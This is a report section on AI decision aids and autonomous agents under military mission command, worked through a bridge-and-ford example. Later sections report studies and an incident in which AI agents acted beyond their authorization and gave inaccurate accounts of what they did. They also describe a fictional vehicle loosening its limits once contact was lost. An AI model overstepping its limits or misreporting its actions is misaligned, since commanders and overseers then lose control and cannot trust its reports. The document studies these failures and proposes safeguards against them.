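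If an exercise uses a realistic error rate, such as one in 100 recommendations, an officer who gets 20 recommendations has only about an 18% chance of seeing a faulty one. Trainers will therefore have to include more faults than a real aid would produce, without telling the officers how many to expect.

These exercises do little for a captain who spots the fault but follows the recommendation anyway because it is on record. His behaviour depends on how his commander has responded to earlier mistakes. If a battalion commander questions only the officers who overrode the aid, his captains will soon stop overriding it. Trainers could test for this by giving a captain good reasons to override the aid, arranging for the override to turn out wrong, and watching how the battalion commander treats him afterwards.

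## Can AI help subordinates act on their commander's intent?

The captain at the ford has to guess whether the battalion plans to use the crossing itself. If an AI decision aid gave him the battalion's plan, a current estimate of the enemy's strength and a count of his remaining explosives, he could decide with much less guesswork, and his superiors wouldn't need to make the decision for him.

The strongest case for AI decision aids under mission command is that they could help subordinates act on their commander's intent. Commanders keep decisions for themselves partly because they doubt that subordinates know enough to make them well, so a tool that keeps subordinates better informed gives commanders less reason to do so. A general has a staff to sort reports, compare plans and check supplies, while a company commander does most of that in his head. Software could give him some of the same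 help, and people at every echelon would still make the decisions.

All this depends on him getting the right information in time and in an amount he can use. Matei and Reed propose in detail how to deliver it.

### Much data up, little guidance down

Matei and Reed say the defining feature of mission command is "information asymmetry", the uneven flow of data up and guidance down. They think that the Army's planning process already works this way, but that staffs filter the data by hand, moving figures between spreadsheets that don't match.

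This is a doubtful definition of mission command, because detailed command also involves sending many reports up and short orders down. "Blow the third pier at 0552" is shorter than most statements of intent. Mission command differs from detailed command in that its orders explain the purpose. The proposal is still useful for keeping a captain from being overwhelmed by reports.

In the first step, which Matei and Reed call condensation, software turns raw video, reports and other feeds into structured records. Computer vision labels roads, waterways and buildings. A graph database stores the links between people, places, events and resources, so an analyst could ask which enemy units depend on one fuel depot. A vector database stores items by meaning, so a search for damaged crossings would also find a report that "the span is in the water".

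The second step, distillation, picks out what a particular commander needs. The commander and staff first write three to five critical information requirements, the questions whose answers would most affect their decisions. In a French procedure Matei and Reed use as an example, software then breaks each question into parts. A fixed rule triggers an alert for a simple part, such as whether a bridge is damaged. For a harder one, such as whether the enemy has changed its posture, people work with the machine. The alerts appear on a single screen, where staff check them and adjust the thresholds.

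Distillation can mean answering standing questions, ranking courses of action (as "options, not directives") or summarizing. In one of Matei and Reed's examples, a battalion commander gets one message that the main supply route is cut, with a recommended alternative, instead of 40 updates about collapsed bridges. A message that short can also get through a weak or jammed network that couldn't carry the 40 updates.

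At its best, the system would send the captain three facts and no instructions: the bridge is down, the enemy is gathering at the ford, and the battalion needs the ford from noon.

### Measuring the flow

Matei and Reed propose four measures, one for each step of John Boyd's OODA loop, which describes decision-making as a cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting.

| Step | Measure | What it records |
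|---|---|---|
| Observe | Data density | How many signals and reports arrive each minute |
| Orient | Fusion latency | How long it takes to turn them into something usable |
| Decide | Decision-cycle compression | How long it takes to get from detection to action |
| Act | User trust | How confident commanders are in the output, and how often they adopt its recommendations |

For the third measure, they cite a simulation by West Point students in which AI decision aids cut the time between detecting a target and firing on it from 11.0 minutes to 7.7.

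The first three measures cover volume and speed, so a headquarters that made every decision itself could score well on all of them. The fourth could reward automation bias. Suppose an aid makes 100 recommendations and ten are wrong. An officer who adopts all 100 gets a perfect score, while one who rejects eight of the bad ones and adopts the rest scores 92. To find out whether the system supports mission command, an army would also have to record who made each decision and how often headquarters overruled a subordinate.

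Matei and Reed acknowledge the objection that better visibility will tempt senior commanders to intervene. They answer that they don't intend a slow creep toward centralized command, and that they want to tune the information at each level so that units in contact can act. But that goal doesn't stop anyone from interfering. Simonetti and Tripodi worry about micromanagement when everyone from the squad upward sees the same picture. Matei and Reed would give the squad less information, but a general could still see what the squad is doing.

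Giving headquarters more information than the captain could strengthen the case for intervening in his decisions. Hill and Niemi propose that whoever best understands the situation should decide, and that will more often be headquarters if it knows everything and the captain knows only what it sends him. Matei and Reed could answer this by applying their filter to headquarters as well. A battalion commander who saw only answers to his own three to five questions would see less of his companies than one with every video feed. But their plan leaves higher headquarters with access to everything, so this limit would depend on the commander choosing not to look at the rest.

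### Who sets the filter

In this system, the commander's questions determine much of what his subordinates see. If the battalion commander asks only whether the bridge is standing, the software reports that it is down, which helps the captain no more than a bare order to destroy it. If the commander asks whether enemy reserves can cross the river before noon, the vehicles at the ford are relevant and the software should report them. A commander who thinks only about the task will therefore mislead his captain through both the order and the information that follows it.

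The commander also shares control of the filter with engineers, who choose how the software ranks reports, and staff officers, who adjust the thresholds. *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines* (Johnson, 2022) cites the AI researcher Stuart Russell, who argues that a system has power over people's "cognitive intake" when it selects what they see without disclosing what it left out. The same omissions relieve overload, so an army can't get that relief without giving the system some of this power.

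A poor filter can still be much better than none. Suppose 200 reports arrive in an hour, four of them matter to the captain, and he has time to read 20. If he picks 20 at random, he will find 0.4 of the four on average. If a filter puts three of the four among his 20, he is far better informed. But he won't know about the fourth, which may well concern something nobody thought to ask about. The filtered screen also looks complete, whereas if he had read at random, he would at least know that he had missed most of the reports.

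The staff review in the French procedure might not find that fourth report, because the staff check only whether alerts were accurate. This exposes false alarms, but not reports that should have produced an alert and didn't. To look for those, the staff would also have to review a sample of the discarded reports. The captain could also write some of the questions himself, and the software could show him everything reported near his position, regardless of how relevant it ranks each report.

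### Shared reference points

Even with the right information, a captain can misread a short statement of intent. Officers avoid this partly by knowing the same examples. Jensen and Kwon describe how American ideas of mission command have drawn on different cases over time, from the outnumbered German defense on the Eastern Front to the armored "Thunder Run" of 2003. Officers who have studied the same case can refer to it in a few words. They build this knowledge through map exercises, tactical decision games, rehearsals and visits to old battlefields.

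Jensen and Kwon argue that AI will augment mission command if leaders and their systems share such reference points. They want the Army to keep a "living inventory" of these points as data and to record how officers make decisions in training, so that engineers can refine the algorithms that sort information and suggest options. In the 2028 battle they imagine, software uses terrain, doctrine and historical cases to propose places to engage the enemy, and platoon leaders refine the proposals.

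They propose four reforms. The Army would set rules for collecting data at the front and moving it to where soldiers need it. It would require every soldier to learn basic tactics, which they say no online course currently requires, and offer more decision games that use AI. All soldiers would learn how AI uses data and how an enemy can manipulate it, and some would get deeper training. Commanders and staffs would practise continually in simulations at their home bases, with recommendations arriving in the volume and at the speed they would face in war.

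The emphasis on practice is sensible, because the Army's surveys suggest that familiarity with the manual does little by itself. But a log of movements in an exercise would omit the useful part, which is the captain's reason for moving. A log might show that the company left the bridge at 0540 and reached the ford at 0610. Software trained on many such logs could learn that a company should go to the nearest ford when a bridge is down, which would be bad advice whenever the battalion needed that ford. The Army would have to ask the captain why he moved and what else he considered.

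The data would also reflect the Army's habits. If captains in exercises usually wait for permission, software that learns from them will tend to recommend waiting. If officers think their evaluators will see the recordings, they will take fewer risks in the exercises meant to teach the software initiative. Jensen and Kwon report no trial of their idea, so nobody yet knows how serious these problems would be.

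### Cheaper prediction and the value of judgment

Some writers expect AI to make people's judgment more important whatever the Army does about training. Goldfarb and Lindsay (2020) take this argument from economics in *Artificial Intelligence in War*. They divide a decision into data, prediction, judgment and action. Prediction means filling in missing information from what is available, and judgment means deciding how much each possible outcome matters. The National Interest's *Artificial Intelligence And the Human Context of War* gives the example of an AI that can predict rain, while a person has to decide whether staying dry is worth carrying an umbrella.

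Goldfarb and Lindsay expect machine learning to raise the demand for judgment because it makes prediction easier, and people use judgment together with prediction. Similarly, when bread gets cheaper, people want more butter.

Suppose the captain can only crater the approaches to the ford or leave them alone, and cratering is certain to stop the enemy. The aid's estimate is a 60% chance that the enemy will cross if he leaves them alone. If a crossing would do the battalion ten points of harm and losing its own use of the ford would do four, leaving the approaches alone has an expected harm of six, so he should crater them. If the noon counterattack is the battalion's main effort and losing the ford would do eight points of harm, he should leave the approaches alone, even though the estimate is still 60%. An estimate of 75% wouldn't change that second decision, because he should crater the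 approaches only if the chance of a crossing is above 80%.

The aid can supply the 60%, but it can't work out either value, the four or the eight, from pictures of the river. Those come from the commander's intent, in which the commander tells subordinates roughly how much each outcome matters before anyone knows which choices they will face.

Goldfarb and Lindsay argue that if a commander can fix these values in advance for every situation, he can put them into a machine and apply the same judgment many times, which encourages centralization. They compare this to a diagnosis that always leads to the same treatment, which leaves the doctor little to decide. Diabetes and depression need different treatment in different patients, so a doctor has to judge each case. When military situations vary that much, easier prediction gives people throughout the organization more decisions to make, and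 authority tends to spread out.

They sort military tasks by the quality of the data and the difficulty of the judgment:

| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| **Clear judgment** | Machines have the advantage, as in logistics and administration | Automation is risky, as when poor data lead to targeting errors |
| **Difficult judgment** | People and machines work together, as in intelligence and planning | People have the advantage, as in strategy and command |

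A good aid gives the captain better data, but his judgment about the ford is just as difficult. On this view, junior leaders will have to assess whether the data behind a prediction are reliable, decide what the prediction means for the mission, and sometimes reprogram the system. Johnson thinks this burden will probably be too great for them, and doubts that training and recruitment can solve the problem.

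Johnson is also more pessimistic about the tools. He argues that AI can't reliably complement human judgment in war, and that its spread will make people more important throughout the chain of command. These claims are consistent, since an army that depends on unreliable tools needs people at every level to catch errors. He emphasizes what Boyd called orientation, in which people use experience, culture and new information to make sense of what they observe. But he argues from theory rather than from tests of officers using AI. He also wrote in 2022, before language models were in common use, so his general claims about what machines can't do need testing against current ones.

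The economic argument assumes that prediction and judgment stay separate. Johnson expects the line between them to blur, partly because people under pressure defer to machines. Language models blur it further, because a recommendation to crater the ford combines an estimate of what the enemy will do with an assumption about how much the battalion needs the crossing. A captain who accepts the recommendation also accepts that assumption, perhaps without noticing it. He could check it more easily if the aid gave him the 60% estimate and left him to supply the values.

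The argument also doesn't establish who will do the judging. Generals could insist on exercising judgment themselves even as it becomes more valuable. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect judgment to spread to more people, but they warn that this gives more people a veto over each decision and could paralyze an organization. If ten people must judge whether to block a ford, the army has involved more people in the decision without delegating it to the captain.

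Needing more judgment does not mean that armies will have it. A later article, *Prediction and Judgment* (Goldfarb and Lindsay, 2022), cautions that war may not offer the good data and clear judgment that AI requires. If relying on AI weakens officers' skills, as evidence from medicine suggests it might, armies could have less judgment available when they need more.

### Smaller staffs

AI agents might also help subordinates by shrinking the headquarters above them. Jensen makes this case in *AI is About to Radically Alter Military Command Structures* (American University, 2025). He argues that modern staffs still have a structure Napoleon would recognize, but have grown so large as armies took on air, space and information that coordinating them puts mission command at risk. Their command posts are also easy to find. In a satellite image of an American brigade training in California, they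 show up as bright patches of electronic emissions.

Jensen wants agents to take over routine work such as searching doctrine, drafting plans and updating estimates, so that a smaller team can spend its time asking what might go wrong. He led a team at the Center for Strategic and International Studies that compared designs for such a staff in three scenarios: a blockade, missile strikes and an island landing. In one design, the Adaptive Staff Model, people and agents continuously revise the plan and give the commander options. Jensen reports that it outperformed the alternatives in every scenario with several AI models, but he doesn't give the scores in his article. All three scenarios are large campaigns, so the result is little evidence of how the design would work in a battalion.

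A smaller staff should help subordinates because fewer people would send them questions and corrections. But Jensen also expects AI agents to let a small team manage several planning groups at once, and a commander could use that capacity to write more detailed orders. He warns that untrained users tend to let models replace their own critical thinking, and that general models contain more information about pop culture than about war.

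Goldfarb and Lindsay expect AI to add to the work of coordinating and maintaining systems, which would tend to enlarge staffs rather than shrink them. They see today's larger headquarters and better-educated personnel as signs that judgment has already spread. Both views could be partly right, because agents may replace some jobs and create others. Suppose a staff of 60 has 40 people compiling information and 20 weighing options. If agents replace 30 of the compilers but the headquarters needs 15 people to check and maintain the agents, the staff shrinks to 45. If it needs 30 people for that work, the staff stays at 60.

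Matei and Reed would cut support personnel and keep the senior officers who advise on life-and-death decisions. This would protect experienced judgment in the short term, but junior officers learn how headquarters staff think partly by doing the routine work there. A captain who has spent a year compiling a battalion's plans may be better at guessing why the battalion commander wants a ford.

### When the link fails

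The captain's radio is dead, so headquarters can't help him at the ford, but an AI aid running on his own device still could. *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process* predicts that such aids will let a unit analyse its situation and act within the commander's intent without further direction, but it presents this as a concept and reports no tests.

A local aid could examine video from the company's own drone, identify the vehicles at the ford and estimate how long they would need to cross. It could also search the orders and maps already on the device. But it would have no information about whether the battalion had changed its plan since the radio failed. If the device showed the enemy's position from a 0400 report without giving the time, the captain might trust it more than he should.

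A cut-off unit therefore depends heavily on what it received before the link failed. This creates a problem for Matei and Reed's approach, which would show tactical units only what helps them act quickly. While the captain was on his way to destroy the bridge, the noon counterattack might have looked irrelevant to his task, and a strict filter would have left it out. But he needs to know about it once the bridge is down and he can't ask. A better filter would send only urgent messages to his screen and store the wider plan, including the intent of the commander two levels up, on the device where he could look it up.

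The enemy could capture that device and read the plan. They could also intercept information without capturing any equipment. Johnson recalls that in 2009 Shiite militia fighters used off-the-shelf software to hack into unsecured video from American Predator drones. The Army would have to weigh that danger against the harm of leaving the captain to guess. But some of what he needs loses its value quickly. A plan to cross at noon is of little use to the enemy by one o'clock, and the device could delete it by then.

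## Can an AI system itself be given commander's intent?

So far, a captain has made the decision at the river, even when an AI aid supplied the facts. Suppose the battalion instead gives the task to an AI agent that plans for a small unmanned unit of two scout drones and a tracked vehicle carrying demolition charges. By 0530 the radio link has failed, the bridge is already down and the enemy is gathering at the ford.

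A person who uses a tool has already decided what it should do. If an engineer's timer sets off a charge under a bridge that no longer matters, the timer has still worked properly. A commander who tasks a subordinate leaves part of the decision to the subordinate. The same AI agent is therefore a tool if the battalion gives it a route and a detonation time, and something closer to a subordinate if the battalion gives it a purpose and limits.

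The U.S. Army's communications research center described this range in 2017. Under "command by directive", a person steers one machine by joystick, as bomb-disposal teams do. Under "command by plan", a person sets waypoints on a map and software plans a route between them. Under "command by intent", the system gets only an objective, such as patrolling and securing an area, and works out how to achieve it.

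The last label is an overstatement, because an objective isn't an intent. "Destroy the bridge by 0600" is also an objective, and it gave the captain no guidance once the bridge was down. An agent can't tell that a different area needs securing unless it knows why the battalion wanted the first one secured.

### What acting on intent involves

The agent at the river has to infer that the purpose is to keep the enemy's reserves on the far bank, and then notice that the plan no longer fits. The mismatch is hard to notice because nothing has gone wrong with the task. The bridge is down half an hour before the deadline, and software that checks only whether the span is standing would report success and shut down.

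Next the agent has to choose something else to do within its limits. It could watch the ford with a drone, park the vehicle across the track leading up from the water, or blow craters in the approaches. Finally, it has to stop or report when it reaches a limit. If the battalion has forbidden damage to the ford and nothing else would hold the enemy, the agent should leave the ford alone and keep watching and trying to send a report.

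An agent can fail by doing too little or too much. Anyone who counts only broken limits will end up preferring an agent that waits whenever it meets an obstacle, even if it misses opportunities. Counting only missed opportunities favors an agent that always acts, even if it breaks limits.

### What the captain knows without being told

Miller's *Delegation Architectures* describes interfaces for tasking unmanned vehicles. It gives the example of trained pilots who are told only that the day's task is "airfield denial" and already have a good general picture of the mission. They will fly in, attack and fly out, and may have to suppress air defenses first. Miller's software had the same outline because its designers built it in. The operator still had to enter a target, home base, staging point and rendezvous point, details a human team would also need.

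Language models have since gained much general knowledge, so a battalion would have to explain less to them about bridges and fords. It would still have to explain an officer's habits and what the captain learned by serving in this battalion.

| What the captain supplies unasked | What the battalion would have to tell the agent |
|---|---|
| Destroying the bridge is a means to an end | The purpose, and what to do if the task stops serving it |
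| His own side may want to use the ford | The ford must stay usable for the attack at noon |
| The drones next door belong to another company | Which equipment and files it may use, even if it can reach others |
| A report from 0400 may be wrong by 0530 | How old a report can be before the agent must check it |
| There may be people in the farmhouse by the river | To look for people, and what to do if it can't tell |
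| A silent radio neither cancels his orders nor widens them | What it may do without contact, and what it still may not |
| The colonel will want to hear about anything odd | What to report, including its own departures from the order |
| The job ends when the battalion arrives | When to stop, and not to start anything new afterwards |

An order that covers these points might read:

> 1. Keep enemy reserves on the far bank until 1200, when the battalion will cross at the ford and attack.
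> 2. Destroy the bridge by 0600. If you can't, or if this no longer serves paragraph 1, find another way to serve paragraph 1 within paragraphs 3 and 4.
> 3. Use only the two drones, the vehicle and its charges, and the files in this mission's folder, even if you can get access to more.
> 4. Do not damage the ford or its approaches. Do not detonate a charge if people are within 300 metres or if you can't tell whether they are.
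> 5. Check any report more than 30 minutes old before you act on it.
> 6. Report at once if the enemy starts to cross, if you change the task, or if nothing you are allowed to do will serve paragraph 1.
> 7. If you can't reach us, you may still change the task. Paragraphs 3 and 4 stay in force. Keep trying to report.
> 8. Stop at 1200. Send a full list of what you did, including anything outside this order.

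Its structure is close to that of the authorization contract in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026). The contract separates the instruction, the criteria for completing it and the actions outside the agent's authority.

The order is far longer than the brief paragraph the Army recommends for an intent. The agent doesn't have to remember it as soldiers would, but somebody still has to write it, perhaps at night and in a hurry. A battalion could write most of paragraphs 5 to 8 once and reuse them as standing rules, but it would have to rethink paragraphs 1 to 4 for each mission.

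Paragraph 2 is the one that delegates judgment. The order mentions the ford only as a place the battalion needs, so the agent has to work out for itself that the enemy might use it first. If the battalion added "if the bridge is already down, watch the ford," the agent would probably do better this morning, but only because an officer had thought through the case for it. A battalion that tries to list every such case returns to detailed command and writes longer orders than before.

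### Ways of putting intent into a machine

Miller lists five ways to delegate to a person or a machine and what each requires of the subordinate. The examples from the bridge are this report's own.

| What the supervisor gives | At the bridge | What the subordinate must do |
|---|---|---|
| A goal | Keep the reserves on the far bank until noon | Achieve it by any available means, or report that it can't |
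| A plan | Take this route and detonate at 0552 | Follow it whatever the outcome, or report that it can't |
| Things to avoid | Don't damage the ford | Avoid them, or report that it can't |
| Things to include | Keep one drone over the bridge | Do them, or report that it can't |
| A policy | An enemy crossing costs ten points, losing the ford costs eight | Get the best score it can |

A policy is the most useful of these methods in situations nobody foresaw, because the agent can score any option it thinks of, but it is also the only one without a duty to report. An agent guided only by scores never reaches a point where it has failed, because some option always scores best, however bad they all are. With the points in the table, it would crater the ford without asking anyone once it estimated the chance of a crossing at more than 80%. A goal alone has a similar weakness, because "any available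 means" includes cratering the ford. Miller expects supervisors to combine the methods, and the order above does so.

His team built prototypes of two such systems. In one, called Playbook, an operator picks a type of mission, much as a coach calls a play. The operator can get a workable plan for several aircraft with as few as five selections, and can also specify any part of it in detail. The same screen therefore allows both mission command and detailed command.

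The other prototype used policies to divide scarce network capacity, and had to reconcile the ratings of commanders at different echelons. In Miller's example, a unit's commander rates a request for data at 0.9. The next commander up rates it 0.5 and overrides him. The commander above them rates it 0.7, and the system averages that with the 0.5 to get 0.6. This calculation does roughly what the Army asks officers to do when they fit their intent within that of the commander two levels up.

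Averaging works badly for prohibitions. If the battalion rates cratering the ford at 0.9 and the brigade rates it at zero, the average of 0.45 could still be higher than any other option's. Miller's system also lets a superior set a ceiling, which would solve this. But both prototypes were proofs of concept, and he had not yet tested whether people work better with them.

In *Re-Envisioning Command and Control*, McDowell, Novoseller and colleagues (2024), most of whom work at the Army Research Laboratory, imagine officers talking to the planning software. An officer could give it an objective, forbid some kinds of action, or correct a draft with a remark such as "approach from the opposite direction to avoid being seen." They also point out that staffs repeat themselves, restate each other's ideas and say the same thing in several forms, which helps them understand one another under stress.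 A coded order leaves this repetition out, and new technology often replaces such habits because they look inefficient.

Soldiers use a back brief, in which a subordinate explains the mission to the commander before starting it. An AI agent can do this too, but a language model may restate an order fluently and still fail to act on it. A commander would learn more by asking what the agent would do in a specific situation, such as finding a bridge already down.

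Others would build the intent into the software before the mission starts. In *Synthesized Command & Control* (Breaking Defense, 2026), Elise Annett and James Giordano of the National Defense University argue that the usual requirement for a person to approve a strike comes too late, because by then the software has positioned the forces and ranked the targets. They think approving every earlier step would be too slow. Their alternative, SYNTHComm, turns the commander's intent into constraints, weights and rules for tightening or loosening control, and applies them continuously to whatever the system does.

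They describe it in terms from signal processing. A(f) is the agent's behavior sorted by frequency, or how quickly each part changes. The commander's intent, policy limits and long-term objectives change slowly, while reactions to local conditions change fast. A weighting function, W(f), turns each part up or down, as an equalizer does with bass and treble. The result, S(f), is what the system does.

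In the river example, holding the reserves on the far bank is a slow component and switching from the bridge to the ford is a fast one. If W(f) strongly damps fast changes, the agent stays at the wreck. If it lets them through, the agent goes to the ford, but it might equally chase a decoy truck. Both moves are sudden, so their speed doesn't show which serves the purpose. Annett and Giordano would also make the weights depend on mission priorities and acceptable risk. The agent would have to rely mostly on that part of W(f) to tell the two moves apart, but Annett and Giordano don't specify it or report any tests.

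Murray, Annett and Giordano have since developed the idea for the Army's formal planning process. Their *A Framework for Adaptive Human-AI Teaming in Military Contexts* (2026) gives commanders, staffs and AI complementary roles at each stage. But INSS's *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict*, which also calls for a synthesized command structure, concedes that such systems can't yet interpret intent accurately. SYNTHComm partly avoids this problem because people interpret the intent when they set the weights, but they have to do so before the mission, when nobody knows that the bridge will be down.

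In *The Agentic Database and Military Command*, Annett and Giordano (2025) are wary of letting agents drive military decisions. They warn that a system can exceed its commander's intent when it does something that nobody programmed or anticipated, which they call "insubordination by algorithm". The warning is fair, but surprise is a poor sign of insubordination. The captain's move to the ford would also have surprised his battalion, even though mission command required it.

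### Meaningful human command

Debates about autonomous weapons often centre on "meaningful human control". Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, take this to mean that a person directly oversees a system and can intervene in what it does. They object that it treats autonomous machines as if they needed micromanagement, and that it depends on a steady link which an enemy can jam. They would replace it with meaningful human command, under which a commander delegates authority through intent and the machine acts on its own within those bounds. (An earlier paper by Devitt used the same phrase for instructions that people write in advance, modelled on the directives patients leave for their medical care.)

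Hepworth and colleagues go through the principles of mission command and compare their view with an assessment that Bunker published in 2020.

| Principle | Bunker: does it apply to machines? | Hepworth and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual trust | No | No |
| Shared understanding | In part | Yes, if it means confidence that the machine works |
| Commander's intent | In part | Yes |
| Mission orders | In part | Yes |
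| Disciplined initiative | In part | Yes, within set bounds |
| Risk acceptance | Yes | Yes |

Bunker gave four mixed answers, and Hepworth and colleagues change all of them to "yes". Mutual trust stays at "no" because a machine can't have confidence in a commander, even if the commander has confidence in it. The "yes" for risk acceptance is questionable. Hepworth and colleagues mean that a machine can estimate risks and manage them once a commander has chosen among the options. In the Army's manual, accepting risk also means that a commander tolerates honest mistakes so that subordinates will dare to act, and a machine doesn't need that encouragement.

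They support the new answers partly with recent progress in AI and partly with an invented story. In the story, a soldier is badly wounded, and enemy air defenses rule out evacuation by air. The commander turns to an unmanned ground vehicle, which offers three routes: one fast and exposed, one partly covered, and one slow and well hidden. The commander picks the partly covered route and tells the vehicle to put concealment before speed. The vehicle must report immediately if its risk of detection rises above normal limits, and it must notify the commander with a recommendation if it leaves the route and adds more than 5% to the journey. The vehicle gives a back brief and sets off.

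Dust on the trail makes the vehicle easier to spot, so it slows down, adding 2% to 3% to the journey, and informs the commander. It then reaches a fallen tree, and going around it would add 7%. The vehicle sends a message about the detour, detects that the message was not delivered, and takes the detour anyway. The commander finds out when the vehicle is partway along, and approves.

Hepworth and colleagues think a good human subordinate would have done the same. The decision fits the Army's rules fairly well, since the vehicle couldn't reach its commander, delay was dangerous and the detour served the intent. On a one-hour journey, the detour would exceed the limit by little more than a minute.

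The precedent is more worrying than the minute. The vehicle relaxes its limits when it loses contact, so an enemy can loosen them by jamming the link. The commander's approval is also a weak safeguard, because it comes after the vehicle has acted.

An army could reduce this danger by deciding in advance which limits may give way. The commander wants to hear from the vehicle when it reaches the 5% limit, but it can reasonably go past that limit if nobody answers. Paragraph 7 of the bridge order, however, keeps a ban on damaging the ford in force even when there is no radio contact. Even a precise number needs some explanation, because a 3% slowdown followed by a 3% detour would break a 5% limit on total delay but not a 5% limit on each delay.

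The story shows what intent addressed to a machine would look like, but the vehicle's success is fictional. The paper says real systems would need more autonomy than today's robots have, responsible design, and much better communication in both directions. It also notes that studies of shared understanding between people and robots measure how well the people understand the robot, and that there is no agreed way to measure how well the robot understands the people. For now, a commander can judge an agent's grasp of the intent only from its answers and behavior.

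### Nichols and his basement force

Major Cody Nichols, a US Air Force cyber officer, thinks armies should start giving AI agents commander's intent now. In *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It* (Nichols, 2026), he argues that the Department of Defense should treat agents as subordinates by putting them under commanders, qualifying them on real missions, running them on models that units control, and leaving the risk with people.

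His evidence comes from a hobby. Since 2023 he has run AI agents, now dozens of them, on six graphics cards and a stack of small computers in his Maryland basement. The agents look for underpriced AI hardware and buy it before resellers can. He gives them an intent, and they keep working when he can't be reached. He says he knows agents can receive intent because he failed at giving it, refined his method and eventually learned how.

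This is more practical experience than most writers on the subject can offer, but it is weak evidence about war. The price clearly measures a purchase's success, and the purpose hardly changes from week to week. Scalpers compete with his agents but don't try to deceive or destroy them. Nichols gives no figures on how often his agents have misread him or exceeded their limits, and he acknowledges that nobody else audits the system and that experience in a basement doesn't carry over to combat.

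He also defines mission command loosely, as centralized planning and decentralized execution, so his agents may have just carried out finished plans and never faced a situation like the one at the ford.

Nichols's advice on qualifying agents is more persuasive. He cites results from METR, a nonprofit that measures what tasks AI models can complete. In all six attempts, Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, solved a robotics task that takes a person 30 hours, but it failed twice on a ten-second task that a model three years older had solved. Commanders can assume that a captain who can plan a river crossing can also read a map, but they can't safely make the same assumption about an agent. Nichols therefore wants them to look at each agent's record on the tasks their missions involve. Miller similarly held that a supervisor who doubts a subordinate's abilities should give more explicit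 instructions and closer oversight.

Nichols also insists that agents must run on hardware the unit controls, because a contract or policy dispute with a vendor can cut the unit off from a remote model, just as enemy jamming can.

He proposes year-long trials under about half a dozen officers who understand both agents and mission command. Each unit would have ten people, including a lawyer, an officer who certifies the technology and five sergeants, and agents would do everything else. The units would begin with intelligence and cyber operations and hold back from using physical force. Each would record its model versions, its mission orders, the tasks agents gave one another and every human intervention. These records could supply the evidence that his own system lacks.

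Whether to call the agents subordinates matters less. Nichols notes that the Army classes its mine-detecting dogs as a specialized detection tool, yet assigns dog teams missions and tracks their readiness. He gives more weight to a June 2026 national security memorandum, which orders new rules to ensure that autonomous systems "respect the chain of command". In his view, only something that could break a rule can respect one, so the memorandum implies that agents are subordinates. But the ability to break rules makes an agent harder to command, and it doesn't make the agent answerable as a subordinate would be. Nichols leaves that accountability with the commander.

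If Congress authorizes the planned Autonomous Warfare Command, the military will soon have an organization to work on this question. The Pentagon wants the command in initial operation by October 1, 2027, according to Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*.

### Do agents stay within their limits?

Research published in 2026 is less encouraging than the Nichols example. Zhang and colleagues found that agents acted outside their authority in 19.2% of runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% to 26.6% depending on the model, its settings and the software around it. Agents overstepped more often under the ordinary pressures of a job (23.5%) than when someone had planted malicious instructions (17.6%). Having agents reason for longer made almost no difference overall.

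More capable models may be worse at staying within their authorization. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (Cao, Zeng et al., 2026) found that the models that completed at least 90% of their tasks overstepped in 43% to 61% of runs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 92% of its tasks, but only 40% without overstepping. The models that overstepped least tended to complete fewer tasks. Overstepping was rarely necessary, since 86% of the tasks examined were completed within bounds in at least one run. All the tasks contained tempting shortcuts, so these results would overstate how often agents overstep in everyday work.

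Cao and colleagues distinguish limits on data, tools, scope and time. Most breaches of these limits involved data and came early in the task. At the river, the agent might open the brigade's files to find out what the battalion plans for noon. It could well make a better decision about the ford, but it would also have copied the brigade's plans onto a vehicle that the enemy may capture.

Many of the limits in that study were unstated professional norms, which suggests that a written order like the one above would help, but it wouldn't be enough. *ScopeBench* (2026) estimates that when agents could reach a goal only by crossing a stated limit, they crossed it in 13% to 66% of runs, depending on the model.

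OpenAI ran into the same problem with GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October 2026 but shelved in September. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model tended to go beyond its authorized task without checking back, and that in some tests it didn't accurately disclose what it had done. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model had also become better at finishing the job instead of stopping short. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it remains difficult to keep an agent within its scope while still letting it push through obstacles.

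An army that wants disciplined initiative from an agent needs that same balance. The agent must have enough initiative not to give up at the wreck and enough discipline not to crater the ford. Astra had more initiative than its predecessor but less discipline, so developers can't count on new models to improve in both. But OpenAI found the fault before release and held the model back, which suggests that testing can catch at least some of these failures.

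The inaccurate reports could harm an army more than the overstepping, because a commander decides how much to delegate by looking at what a subordinate did last time. Paragraph 8 of the bridge order calls for a full account of the agent's actions, and a commander would need to compare that account with a log the agent can't edit.

Important limits also need technical enforcement, not just instructions. The battalion could load only the mission's files onto the vehicle and have engineers lock its firing circuit everywhere except near the bridge. The agent would then be unable to crater the ford, whatever it concluded about the battalion's intent, so the battalion could safely give it more freedom in everything else. The drawback is that the lock also holds when breaking the limit would be right. If the battalion cancelled its attack and the enemy began to cross, a captain who learned of the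 change could crater the ford, but the locked agent could not.

Zhang and colleagues found that agents that consulted their user before completing the task overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for the rest. Consulting may not be the cause, because agents may ask more often in cases that were less tempting anyway. An agent that has lost contact with its commander also can't consult, so it should raise likely problems during the back brief, while the commander can still answer.

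Even a low rate of overstepping matters when an army uses many agents. If agents overstepped in one mission out of 100, a force that gave them 300 missions a day would have about three cases to deal with daily. Whether that is too many depends partly on how often human officers overstep in the same situations, which an army would also have to measure.

Trial units of the kind Nichols proposes could do this in training. They could give captains and agents the same set of orders, written so that in half the cases the right choice is to abandon the task for something better, and in the other half it is to stop and report. A subordinate that always made the same one of these choices would be right half the time. To do better, it would have to tell the two kinds of situation apart.

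## Can mutual trust and responsibility extend to a machine?

If an AI agent does well in such trials, going to the ford when the purpose requires it and stopping when it reaches a limit, the battalion commander has good reason to rely on it. But between people, mission command depends on mutual trust, in which both sides take a risk. The commander must answer for whatever the captain does at the ford. The captain gives up the safety of following orders literally because he expects the commander to defend him if he makes an honest mistake.

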